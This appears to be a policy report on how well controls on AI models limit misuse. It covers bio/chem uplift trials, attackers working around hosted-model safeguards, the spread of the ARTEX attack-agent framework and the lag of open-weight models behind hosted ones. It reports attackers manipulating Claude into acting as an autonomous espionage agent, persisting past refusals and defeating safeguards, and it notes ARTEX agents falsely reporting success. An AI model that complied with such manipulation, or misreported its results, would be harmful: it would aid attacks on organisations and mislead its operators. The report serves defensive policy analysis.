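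For Mythos 5.1, released later in 2026, Anthropic relied mainly on experts' ratings of how much the model helped. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, accepts Anthropic's conclusion that the model probably can't replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. But it criticises the evidence as subjective and dependent on very few people, including only three chemistry experts, and objects that Anthropic did not have an independent body check its conclusion. Anthropic reports that two of the chemists compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it zero, the rating for help no better than textbooks or a simple web search.

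### Why written and laboratory results differ

Even with a correct written answer, someone still has to do the laboratory work. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn physical techniques better from a demonstration than from text.

But hands-on skill is only part of the explanation. More than half of the people without models completed core task A, which the researchers had expected to be hard because it depends on practical technique. Core task B, where models gave no advantage in the end, required more detailed design work, and the models often got the details wrong. People with models asked for their first materials sooner than people without them, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

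Novices also got less from the models than they could have. In the Active Site trial, 40% of people with models never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a problem. Participants may also have struggled to tell good advice from bad. But encouraging more use may not be enough, since heavier users did no better on core task A. Over time, people with models came to see them as less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

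In an essay for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, a co-author of the trial says it is still unclear whether such trials overstate or understate a model's real-world effect. They could understate it if people learn to use models better, or if other companies build tools that make models easier to use.

Chance has a bigger effect on the laboratory results because so few people finished. In the internet-only group, 18% completed core task B and 12% completed core task C. If success on the two tasks had been unrelated, about 2% would have completed both, but 6.6% completed both and also core task A. A few capable people therefore account for most of the full completions, and the result depends heavily on how many of them are in each group.

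The models tested are also out of date. Four leading models came out while the Active Site trial was running, and developers have released several generations since. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, novices with models scored 28% on a set of virology questions on which experts scored 22%. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on the same set by itself. Newer models could well help novices more in the laboratory too. But high scores on written tests had already led many experts to expect a bigger effect in 2025 than the Active Site trial found, so better scores alone can't show how much that help has grown.

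None of these trials measured help with cyberattacks, and their results may be a poor guide to it. An attacker can do most or all of the work on a computer, where a model can read error messages, correct its own mistakes and sometimes do the task itself. The attacker therefore has much less need to turn written advice into physical work. But defenders respond to attacks on real systems, and a set of written questions doesn't include that response.

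### Whether experts gain more than novices

Some people who work on biosecurity think that trials of novices measure the wrong group. Someone with partial training can ask precise questions, notice bad answers and carry out good advice. On this view, models will help partly trained people overcome a few specific obstacles long before they can guide a novice through a whole project. If so, the more dangerous effect, on partly trained people, will have been present for some time before a trial detects a large effect on novices.

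Two past cases give this argument some support. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that developed chemical and biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees in science. US investigators attributed the deadly 2001 letter attacks to a senior biodefence researcher.

The trial evidence is less clear. In OpenAI's 2024 study, access to GPT-4 raised experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and students' by 0.25, but neither increase was statistically significant. Anthropic found that chemists with more expertise benefited more from Mythos 5. With Mythos 5.1, people who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught more of its errors, while others carried them into their own work.

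By contrast, several experts who tested Mythos Preview independently concluded that it helped most where the user knew least. One of them warned that this impression could come partly from people missing errors outside their own field.

Anthropic also ran an exercise in which biologists, each working with an expert in using AI, designed ways to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were generalists. With Mythos 5, two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams. Anthropic then repeated the exercise using Mythos 5.1, with two specialists and three generalists. The specialists did slightly better, but graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart.

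These generalists all had PhDs in biology and worked with an AI expert. Their results suggest that a model can make up for a biologist's lack of training in a neighbouring specialism, but they provide little evidence about whether it can make up for having no scientific training. Every team had the model, so the exercise did not measure how much either group gained from it.

Part of the disagreement comes from assuming that the largest gain creates the greatest danger. Suppose a tutor raises a beginner's score from 10 to 50 and an advanced student's from 72 to 82, in a course with a pass mark of 80. The beginner gains four times as many points, but only the advanced student passes. Models could likewise help novices more on average but make a bigger practical difference to people who were already close to succeeding.

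Novices deserve attention because they far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million would attempt a mass-casualty attack, regardless of education. A country of 300 million people would have 300 such people, while a group of 200,000 biologists with PhDs would have an average of 0.2. The biologists would account for more expected successes only if each attacker among them was over 1,500 times as likely to succeed as each of the others. That is possible if a novice's chance is close to zero, but then even a modest increase in that chance could matter a great deal. The assumption that education doesn't affect intent may also be wrong.

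A laboratory trial with both novices and trained scientists would best settle the dispute. None of the trials above compared trained scientists' laboratory work with and without a model. Experts are harder to recruit than novices and differ more from one another, so it is hard to form two comparable groups. Researchers could partly avoid this problem by giving each expert two similar tasks, one with a model and one without, and varying the order.

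Who gains most from a model's help affects which controls are worth having. If novices gain most, a control that leads people to give up could do a lot of good. If people with partial training are the greater concern, developers have to worry more about patient users and about applicants to trusted access programmes with genuine qualifications.

### What a null result says about a control

A null result means that a trial did not detect an effect, which could be zero or too small for the trial to detect. If 6.6 people in every 100 would complete the core tasks with the internet alone, Active Site's confidence interval runs from about 1.6 to 17 completions with models. A control that completely withheld the models could therefore have prevented anywhere from zero to about 11 completions per 100 people. These are completions of harmless tasks by paid volunteers, so they can't be read as numbers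 of attacks.

The result is still evidence against a large effect. Models from mid-2025 clearly did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers in eight weeks. If they had raised success to 40%, as the researchers' planning figures assumed, the trial would almost certainly have detected it. This weakens the case for heavily burdening legitimate users of those models with controls meant to stop novices from doing this kind of work. The trial provides much less evidence about controls on later models, or about controls on what trained people can get from models.

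Trials like this also can't measure whether access to a model makes more people try. Active Site recruited and paid its participants, so it decided in advance how many people would take part. Yet participants with models were more likely to start the tasks and get through the early steps. Outside a trial, access to models could therefore lead to more attempts, even if each attempt were no more likely to succeed.

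A positive result does not prove that a control is valuable either. Zhang and colleagues measured the large improvement in their trial against using the internet without AI, so the models' marginal uplift could be much smaller. Anthropic's comparison of Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6 comes closer to measuring marginal uplift, and the AI developer Reflection has compared two open-weight models.

How much a developer should rely on a null result also depends on whether it can tighten the model's safeguards after release. The METR essay points out that the provider of a hosted model can do this if a later trial finds more uplift. The danger in the meantime may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. The developer of an open-weight model can't tighten its safeguards after release, so the same null result is a weaker reason to release it.

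## How attackers respond to controls on hosted models

People in an uplift trial use whatever tools the researchers give them, but attackers choose their own. An attacker who runs into a provider's controls and doesn't give up can keep trying under false pretences, get access through someone else, or switch to another model. Evidence about these choices comes from providers' misuse reports, government alerts, and servers or chat histories that attackers accidentally left open to researchers.

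### Persisting under false pretences

In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group it links to the Chinese state was using Claude for espionage. The group manipulated Claude into working as an autonomous attack agent, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. It targeted about 30 organisations and got into a few. People had to step in at only four to six decision points in the whole campaign, according to Tessl's *Anthropic details how attackers are weaponising Claude Code*.

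Anthropic spent ten days investigating and banned the group's accounts as it identified them. It also warned affected organisations and informed the authorities. The bans cut the group off from those accounts, but by then Claude had already gathered tens of thousands of files for the group to take. The ten days do not include anything the group did before Anthropic noticed it.

An attacker can be persistent without a state's resources. Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, one person broke into nine Mexican government agencies with the help of two American hosted models, according to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026). The attacker used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for the intrusions and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to analyse the stolen data. Researchers who recovered material from the attacker's servers counted 1,088 instructions and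 5,317 resulting commands over 34 sessions. The two companies' controls may have slowed the attacker during those roughly seven weeks, but they didn't make this person stop.

Talos, Cisco's threat research group, reached a similar conclusion from a larger collection of attackers' chat histories. Talos' *Keep going bro you've got this* reports that most of the attackers got models to comply without any sophisticated method, and that this was true across models and platforms. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's finding that Fable 5 complied with none of a partner's harmful requests. One likely reason for the difference is that the partner sent single, plainly harmful requests, whereas the attackers in Talos' collection worked on long projects whose purpose was not always obvious at the start.

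Safeguards that took effect late still made some attackers work much harder. One man with little understanding of programming used a model to build a tool for flooding websites with traffic. The model had already given him a basic version before it began refusing his requests. But he couldn't repair or improve the tool himself, so he had to try to get past the refusals each time he found a fault. A skilled programmer could have finished the work alone. Late refusals therefore probably slow novices more, because they depend on the model for longer.

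Talos also found that novices got tools that worked but did little, while skilled attackers built highly effective ones. This is consistent with the uplift trials, which suggest that people need some expertise to turn a model's help into results.

Bans are weakest against organisations that can open accounts in bulk. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities into their own models. The accounts exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude, fewer than 700 each on average, so losing any one of them mattered little. Copying a model is a different offence from breaking into a computer, but if it improves a rival model that has weaker controls, it gives attackers a better substitute for Claude.

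### Buying and stealing access

Some attackers use a hosted model without having their own account. The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) in November. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that it attributes the falling cost of attacks largely to hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API is the connection through which software sends requests to a hosted model. A reseller obtains this access and sells it on, so the provider's identity checks and bans affect the reseller or the reseller's victims instead of the buyer.

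Resellers' prices would be a good measure of friction. If people pay $150 for access that costs $100 from the provider, avoiding the provider's controls must be worth at least $50 to them. A price below $100 would suggest that resellers can get stolen or fraudulent access cheaply and in quantity, which would be a bad sign for the controls. Officials have published little about prices, so the size of this friction is mostly unknown.

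There is better evidence that illicit access is plentiful. Anthropic's February report described one network of intermediaries that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Amazon found groups linked to China stealing customers' credentials for AI models (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*). The thieves used the stolen credentials to run the AI models that searched for more credentials.

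These thieves pay almost nothing to use a hosted model, because the victims receive the bills. Identity checks do little to stop them, since the account belongs to a real customer who may have passed those checks. But stolen access is unreliable. It ends when the owner or the provider notices, and the provider can still refuse particular requests, whoever sends them. People who buy stolen access also have to trust a criminal supplier, who could take their money or sell them a weaker model than the one they paid for.

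### Switching to another model

Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, documented an attacker who tried American models and then used a Chinese one to carry out his attacks. Unit 42 traced him to Zhuhai, China. It could see his files because his AI agent had mistakenly published them online.

He had set up Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, through an intermediary. The surviving Claude Code history contains little more than connection tests. His Codex conversations were not on the server, but OpenAI confirmed that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules. After he kept trying, and before Unit 42 contacted the company, OpenAI disabled an account that it believes was his.

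OpenAI's controls therefore worked as designed, but the attacker carried on with models from DeepSeek, which he used to choose targets and attempt break-ins automatically. Those attempts failed because of how the targets had set up their systems. In separate manual attacks, he stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 systems belonging to others. It is impossible to tell whether he would have done better with the American models.

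He used DeepSeek's models through the company's own hosted service, so DeepSeek could have refused his requests or closed his account. He had switched from providers with stricter controls to one with looser controls. If DeepSeek had blocked him too, he could still have found another company that runs its models or set one up himself, because DeepSeek also releases the weights, but either would have taken more work.

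### How ARTEX spread after its author withdrew it

The largest body of evidence on attackers' choice of model comes from ARTEX, a program that directs teams of AI agents to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. A Chinese developer released it in July 2026 for authorised security testing. ARTEX contains no AI model, so each user has to connect it to one, which may be American or Chinese, hosted or open-weight. Attackers' use of ARTEX can therefore show which models they choose when the rest of the software is the same.

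The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that various attackers have used ARTEX since at least August. Thieves took personal information about some 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Another attack, on a backup service run by the software company ConnectWise, gave the intruders access to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems. Microsoft attributed that attack to hackers backed by the Chinese state, according to Greig. In some intrusions, the attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

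On 8 October, after reports of abuse, the developer removed ARTEX from GitHub. Other people had already made copies. An English translation appeared on GitHub the same day, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026), and by 24 November users had copied the translation more than 6,900 times. A commercial version is also available.

Several security companies have counted ARTEX consoles, the web pages people use to operate the program. The earliest counts came out on 5 November, in Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) and in *ARTEX* (2026), which Lake wrote for Censys. Intezer later counted consoles over almost six months.

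| Count | What it includes | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Check Point, early November | Systems that had hosted ARTEX at any time | 2,557 |
| Check Point, early November | Live consoles open to the internet | 1,608 |
| Lake, early November | Hosts with exposed consoles | 1,465 |
| The Hacker News, 1 June to 24 November | All exposed consoles that Intezer found | 8,427 |
| The Hacker News, last week of that period | Exposed consoles online | About 4,200 |

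The FBI's figure of over 1,600 exposed consoles matches Check Point's count. The true number of installations is probably much higher, because many would be behind firewalls or on private networks. But many of the consoles in Intezer's total belong to researchers and professional security testers, and a console that moves to a new internet address is counted twice. Half the consoles were reachable for about eight days or less.

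Intezer first saw 7,596 of the 8,427 ARTEX consoles after the withdrawal. Fewer than ten new ones appeared each week in August, compared with 900 to 1,300 a week after 8 October. The withdrawal didn't stop ARTEX from spreading, but these figures can't show whether it slowed the spread. News of successful attacks was drawing attention to the program at the same time, and the translation let people who don't read Chinese use it. Without the withdrawal, growth might have been slower because there would have been less publicity, or faster because the original would have been easier to find.

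When the developer withdrew ARTEX, he could take down his own page but not other people's copies, which is also the problem with recalling an open-weight model. He acted more than two months after the release, when attackers had already been using the program for weeks. A hosted service could have cut off all its users on the same day.

The NCSC named five other programs like ARTEX and expects particular tools to come and go. In early December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) described ARTEX as one example of a broader shift towards largely automated attacks, with campaigns against critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

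### Which models ARTEX users chose

According to the FBI, Chinese models are the most common on copies of ARTEX that attackers control, and DeepSeek's Flash models dominate. Flash is the cheap, fast version of DeepSeek's main model. The FBI attributes its popularity to a good balance of capabilities, relatively low cost and no observable safeguards, but doesn't estimate how much each contributed.

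Much of what is public about these choices comes from ten ARTEX consoles whose operators accidentally exposed their full databases. Check Point found them and could read which models the operators had connected, what instructions they gave and what the agents did. *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (Gibson, 2026) reports that DeepSeek Flash was the most common choice and that three of the ten had American models set up. The FBI's finding seems to rest partly on the same ten databases, so it is only partly independent confirmation.

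State-linked attackers have made the same choice. The security company CrowdStrike found that Vapor Panda, a group it links to China, used ARTEX with DeepSeek against more than 200 organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026). It reported extensive intrusions at two Latin American foreign ministries and the compromise of a Middle Eastern interior ministry. So a capable group could do serious damage without the best American models.

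Attackers have also failed with ARTEX. One of the operators in Check Point's sample gave agents 292 objectives in a campaign to steal cryptocurrency. The agents exchanged 400,791 messages without further instructions and stole nothing, though some of them wrongly reported success. Better models might have made fewer such mistakes, so switching to a cheap model may have hurt this attacker's campaign. But no one has run the same campaign with an American model.

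### Did guardrails or price drive the choice?

If attackers chose DeepSeek because American models refused to help, the refusals changed their behaviour and perhaps left them with a worse tool. The controls on American models may have made no difference to attackers who chose DeepSeek because it was cheap. The earlier formula for an attacker's loss assumed that the attacker would prefer the hosted model if it had no controls. An attacker who would have picked DeepSeek on price anyway loses nothing from a control on Claude.

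The best evidence for guardrails is what individual attackers did after a refusal. In Check Point's sample, guardrails triggered only when one operator was using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and that operator then switched to more permissive Chinese models. The operator had already chosen an expensive model and its price had not changed, so the refusals are the most likely reason for the switch, though price may have influenced the choice of replacement.

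When a model refused a task, one of the attackers whose chat histories Talos collected switched to an uncensored model, which completed it. Unit 42 thinks the controls on Western models likely led the attacker it studied to the most permissive model he could find. He didn't record his reasons, but OpenAI confirmed that it refused requests and disabled an account, which makes Unit 42's interpretation more convincing.

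The case for price rests on how much text automated attacks consume. *36 миллиардов токенов и три полезных сертификата. Хакеры узнали настоящую цену ИИ* (Antipov, 2026) gives costs for two campaigns from Check Point's sample. In one, an operator used agents to attack websites that sell certificates for signing iPhone apps. Over two weeks, the models processed 36 billion tokens, the fragments of text that providers charge for. This cost between $700 and $1,500, or about two to four cents per million tokens. The agents stole more than 300 certificates, but only three were usable, so each usable one cost about $230 to $500.

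DeepSeek's V4 Flash is 10 to 25 times cheaper than entry-level rivals such as Anthropic's Claude Haiku, according to VentureBeat's *How DeepSeek's radical architecture is shattering Silicon Valley's token moat*. If the certificate thief was using Flash, the same number of tokens from one of those rivals would have cost between $7,000 and $37,500, or at least $2,300 per usable certificate. The comparison is rough because a better model might have needed fewer tokens, but it suggests that many opportunistic criminals would avoid American models for long automated campaigns even if those models never refused anything.

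Price matters less when a campaign is small or its results are valuable. The second campaign cost between $180 and $360 over five days and found working logins for about 6,000 video game accounts, at three to six cents each. Even at 25 times the price, each login would have cost no more than $1.50. A few thousand dollars is unlikely to determine which model a state-backed group uses, so price is a weaker explanation for Vapor Panda's use of DeepSeek.

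Guardrails may not explain the preference for DeepSeek either. ARTEX is a Chinese program, and 80% of the consoles for which Intezer could read the interface language were in Chinese, so many users may have picked a model they already knew. Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer their models in China, so an attacker there would need a foreign account or an intermediary. Country restrictions could explain some of those attackers' preference for DeepSeek, even if they never saw a refusal.

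Seven of the ten exposed consoles had no American model set up. Their operators may have expected refusals, wanted to save money or never considered American models, and the records would look the same in each case. The sample gives one clear example of guardrails causing a switch, but it can't show how common such switches are.

People who use stolen credentials don't pay for the model, so their choices could help to separate the two explanations. If they mostly use American models, price probably keeps other attackers away from those models. If they still prefer DeepSeek, guardrails or habit would be the better explanation. Researchers could also watch whether attackers leave a cheap model when it gets stricter safeguards but keeps its price. If they did, the safeguards would be the probable reason.

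Current evidence suggests that price and refusals both matter, but to different attackers. Price is enough to explain why an opportunistic criminal would run billions of tokens through DeepSeek, while refusals explain why someone who had already paid for Opus 5.5 moved away from it. Refusals can also make a model more expensive to use. An attacker who leaves agents unattended for days gains little from a model that keeps refusing, because a person then has to step in, which adds a labor cost on top of the price per token.

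### Which attackers never appear in the evidence

Providers can report only the misuse they catch. Anthropic's account of the 2025 espionage campaign shows that the company can detect a large and unusual operation, but not how many smaller ones it missed. An increase in banned accounts from one year to the next could mean more misuse or better detection.

Researchers who find exposed servers mostly see careless attackers. Check Point could read the databases of ten out of 2,557 systems, and only because their owners had left them open. Careful attackers may choose models differently. For example, they may be more willing to run an open-weight model on their own machines, where no provider records what they do. But even skilled groups make mistakes. Vapor Panda intermittently exposed its files, which let CrowdStrike recover transcripts of what the group's agents had done.

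Neither kind of source has much information about people who gave up. Suppose 1,000 people ask a hosted model for help with an attack and it refuses them all. If 900 lose interest, 80 switch to another model and 20 persist until they succeed, investigators who study the resulting attacks will see only the last two groups. Every attacker they examine will have got round the control, even though it stopped 900 people. That would also be true if it had stopped only 50.

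Cases like those above therefore can't show what proportion of attackers controls stop, but they do show that controls often fail to stop people motivated enough to carry out an attack. Providers are in the best position to count the people who give up, and could publish how many accounts make a clearly harmful request, are refused and never try again. That figure would still overestimate prevention, because some of those people will have switched to another model.

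### What controls provide when they don't prevent an attack

A provider that hosts a model can keep records of what an attacker did with it. Anthropic used its records to reconstruct the espionage campaign and to warn organisations that might not have known about it. With ARTEX and DeepSeek, outside investigators have relied mostly on attackers' mistakes and on traces in victims' systems. When an attacker moves from a provider that monitors misuse to one that doesn't, defenders lose a source of warnings.

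Records are also useful after an attacker has left. OpenAI could tell Unit 42 what had happened on its platform, which helped explain why the attacker relied on DeepSeek. Investigators can also compare records from several companies to identify victims or connect attacks that seemed unrelated. This works less well if the attacker used a reseller or stolen credentials, because the records then lead first to the reseller or the credentials' owner.

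A ban removes, at least for a while, a tool the attacker had chosen over the alternatives. The attacker has to open a new account, buy access or switch to another model. If the ban comes mid-operation, it may also interrupt agents working inside a victim's network. But the interruption may be brief. For example, the operator who left Opus 5.5 already had ARTEX, which can connect to many models.

How much a ban or warning helps depends on when it comes. An intrusion that reaches privileged access in under three hours will be over long before a ten-day investigation ends, so a warning that follows the investigation can't save the first victim. Protecting that victim would take filters that block requests automatically. Warnings from a slower investigation can still help organisations that the attacker hasn't reached yet, and can prompt earlier victims to look for an intruder who may still be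 in their systems.

Victims can sometimes detect the attack themselves. The NCSC found that these automated programs are noisy and therefore easy to spot, though future ones may be stealthier. The current programs exploit familiar weaknesses, and the NCSC thinks good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen. That protection works whichever model the attacker uses.

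## How soon open-weight models catch up

An attacker who switches from a hosted model to an open-weight one is at a disadvantage only until someone releases an open-weight model that is as good. This lag limits how long controls on any particular hosted model can matter. Estimates from 2026 range from about four months to about ten, mostly because researchers test different things and measure the lag differently.

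### How researchers measure the lag

Researchers give the same tests to hosted and open-weight models, find the earliest hosted model that scored as well as the open-weight one, and count the months between the two releases. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model, matched o1-preview's scores on several tests when it came out on 20 January 2025, so the lag on those tests was a little over four months.

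This method measures the age of the hosted models that open-weight models have just matched, so it leaves out those that none has matched yet. A sudden jump in hosted models could take longer to match than earlier advances did, and the measured lag would not reflect that until open-weight models had caught up.

The delay also varies from one capability to another, because open-weight models improve in steps. Suppose a leading open-weight model comes out every six months, and each one matches a hosted model that is five months old. A capability that hosted models gained just before that cut-off reaches open-weight models after five months. One they gained a day later doesn't arrive until the next release, after about 11 months. The average delay is eight months. Researchers will report five months if they measure the delay on release day and eight if they average over the whole period. Defenders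 who plan for five months are being cautious, since most capabilities will take longer to arrive.

### The estimates so far

Open-weight models lagged the leading model by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. For each day in that period, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and counted back to the most recent date when the leading model was not clearly better. It compared the models on a general index that combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models).

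"Not clearly better" is a lenient rule. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the results, and counted the open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open-weight model must score higher outright, the lag grows to six months. By that stricter rule, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, had not caught up with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier. K2.6 scored 151.6 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5, but both scores are uncertain by several points, so the lenient rule could count the two as level.

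The general lag may have grown slightly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an earlier estimate of three months for the period from January 2023 to October 2025.

Cyber abilities matter more for access controls, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested these directly. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months. In AISI's earlier tests of models released from January to September 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

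The lower end of the newer range comes from 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill. The easiest suit a technically minded person with little security experience, and the hardest suit someone with more than ten years of it. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at all four difficulty levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released that February. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

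CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model at its release, but was significantly less capable than the best hosted American models. Across all subjects, GLM-5.2's closest match was GPT-5.2, from December 2025. By CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was four months behind on cyber and six months behind overall.

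A newer estimate uses a version of Epoch AI's index that measures cyber abilities. It combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can write a working exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a software flaw. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, scored 160. That is between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), which gives a lag of six to seven months.

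Judging by the dates, Epoch AI seems to have counted back from October, when it published the comparison. CAISI had already assessed GLM-5.3 by mid-September, so counting back from the model's release would shorten the lag by a month or more and remove most of the apparent disagreement with AISI.

The longest estimate comes from an analysis of 17 benchmarks, with about 110 comparisons. For each benchmark, the analysts set a series of score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first hosted model passing a threshold and the first open-weight model passing it. The lag was four to six months on the nine benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on the eight with private questions.

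| Test | Period or date | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| General index | January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| Nine public benchmarks | First half of 2026 | 4 to 6 |
| Eight private benchmarks | First half of 2026 | 8 to 10 |
| Short cyber tasks | June 2026 | 4 |
| Long simulated network attack | June 2026 | Just under 7 |
| Cyber index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 |

The two rows for June are for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model that AISI tested.

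### Why the estimates differ

Questions from a public benchmark, or close copies of them, can end up in training data, and a model can then score well because it was trained on the answers. Developers can also choose training material that resembles the test. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, presumes that the leading Chinese open-weight developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the leading American companies do, because they want to be seen as close behind. But Lambert also thinks it would be naive to attribute their results to this, and calls their models genuinely strong.

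Private benchmarks can make the lag look longer than it is, for two reasons. To keep the questions secret, testers often run open-weight models through outside companies instead of the developer's own service, and faults in how those companies run a model can lower its score. Testers also tend to try more hosted models than open-weight ones, which gives hosted models more chances to pass a threshold early by luck. The true lag is probably somewhere between the public and private results.

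Leaked test tasks are less likely to explain the short cyber lag, because AISI used its own tasks and still found a lag of four months. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it didn't try to get the best possible performance out of them.

Task length makes a bigger difference there. Besides the short tasks, AISI runs simulated attacks on whole computer networks, including one with 32 steps across about 20 machines that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. On average it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. V4-Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and had not been among the best hosted models for cyber work. V4-Pro therefore lagged the best hosted models by more than seven months on long attacks.

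Small differences in reliability add up over a long task. If one model gets each step right 98% of the time and another 95%, they look almost equal on short tests. Over 32 steps that all have to succeed, the first finishes 52% of the time and the second 19%. Real attacks are usually more like the long task, so an attacker who wants a model to work alone probably faces a longer lag than one who needs help with a single step. But AISI treats its long tests as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. The simulated networks also have no defenders who respond to the attack.

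Epoch AI leaves out models without enough public results, and it notes that leading companies sometimes hold back their best ones. Open-weight models must therefore be further behind what companies have built than behind what they have released. This difference matters for judging restrictions like the one Anthropic placed on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Attackers who depended on public models never had Mythos Preview, so they had to wait until someone else released a comparable model.

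Anthropic thinks catching up took about five months. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, has a strong ability to build complete exploits without human help. In their simulated tests, simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but none worked on Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic sells the rival Claude models, so it has an interest in this comparison.

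GLM-5.3 had not caught up by the equal-score rule, because it scores 160 on Epoch AI's cyber index and Mythos Preview scores 165. The two findings are compatible, because a model can be capable of a kind of work and still succeed less often, or do it less well, than another model. Which rule to use depends on the attacker. Someone who needs one working exploit may care only whether the model can produce it, while a group that attacks hundreds of organisations will notice the difference in success rates.

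A gap in scores is also a poor guide to how long a model will take to catch up. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). Three months later, Moonshot reported that K3's successor scored 81% on a hacking test on which K3 had scored 33%.

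All the direct measurements of lag in dangerous abilities concern cyberattacks, and AISI warns against applying its results to other fields. For biology, there is only indirect evidence. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives GLM-5.2 a score of 56.4% on the text questions from a virology test. Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on a version of the same test, though the questions may have differed. Open-weight models may therefore be close behind on written virology questions, but the laboratory trials showed that this doesn't mean they would be equally useful to someone working in a lab.

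### What the substitute costs

An open-weight model is usually cheaper than the older hosted model it matches. AISI compared the cost per run and the cost per task at the developers' advertised prices. A run was one attempt at a long network attack, using 100 million tokens. The cost per task covers only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

| Pair | Cost of one run | Cost per short task |
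|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | About $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

An attacker could run V4-Pro 71 times for the price of one run with Opus 4.5. The extra attempts are useful if V4-Pro sometimes succeeds, because one success may be enough, but much less useful if it always gets stuck at the same step. V4-Pro's low price therefore makes up for some of its weakness on short tasks, but perhaps very little on long ones.

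These sums are small for any attacker with a budget. Even a difficult job can be affordable. In a controlled test, Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 build working exploits for six versions of Firefox at roughly $1,000 each. Lambert, writing about the same test, points out that an exploit is only one part of an attack.

The prices apply when someone else runs the model. An attacker who runs it privately may have to settle for a smaller one. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the best models from up to a year earlier. For an attacker limited to such a card, the lag may be closer to a year than to four months.

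### What has changed since October

The best hosted models have improved quickly. The leading score on Epoch AI's general index rose from about 159 in April to 174 in November, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). In the months Epoch AI studied, open-weight models were on average eight points behind. If they are still only four months behind, they must also have improved a great deal since May.

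Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. By 3 December, it led the open-weight models on an index kept by the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). None of the lags above include K3.1 Pro, so they could already be too long or too short now.

### What could lengthen the lag

A developer can make its own open-weight model less useful to attackers before release. Before releasing the weights of K3.1 Pro, Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits and reduced it (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Removing cyberattack material from the training data cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

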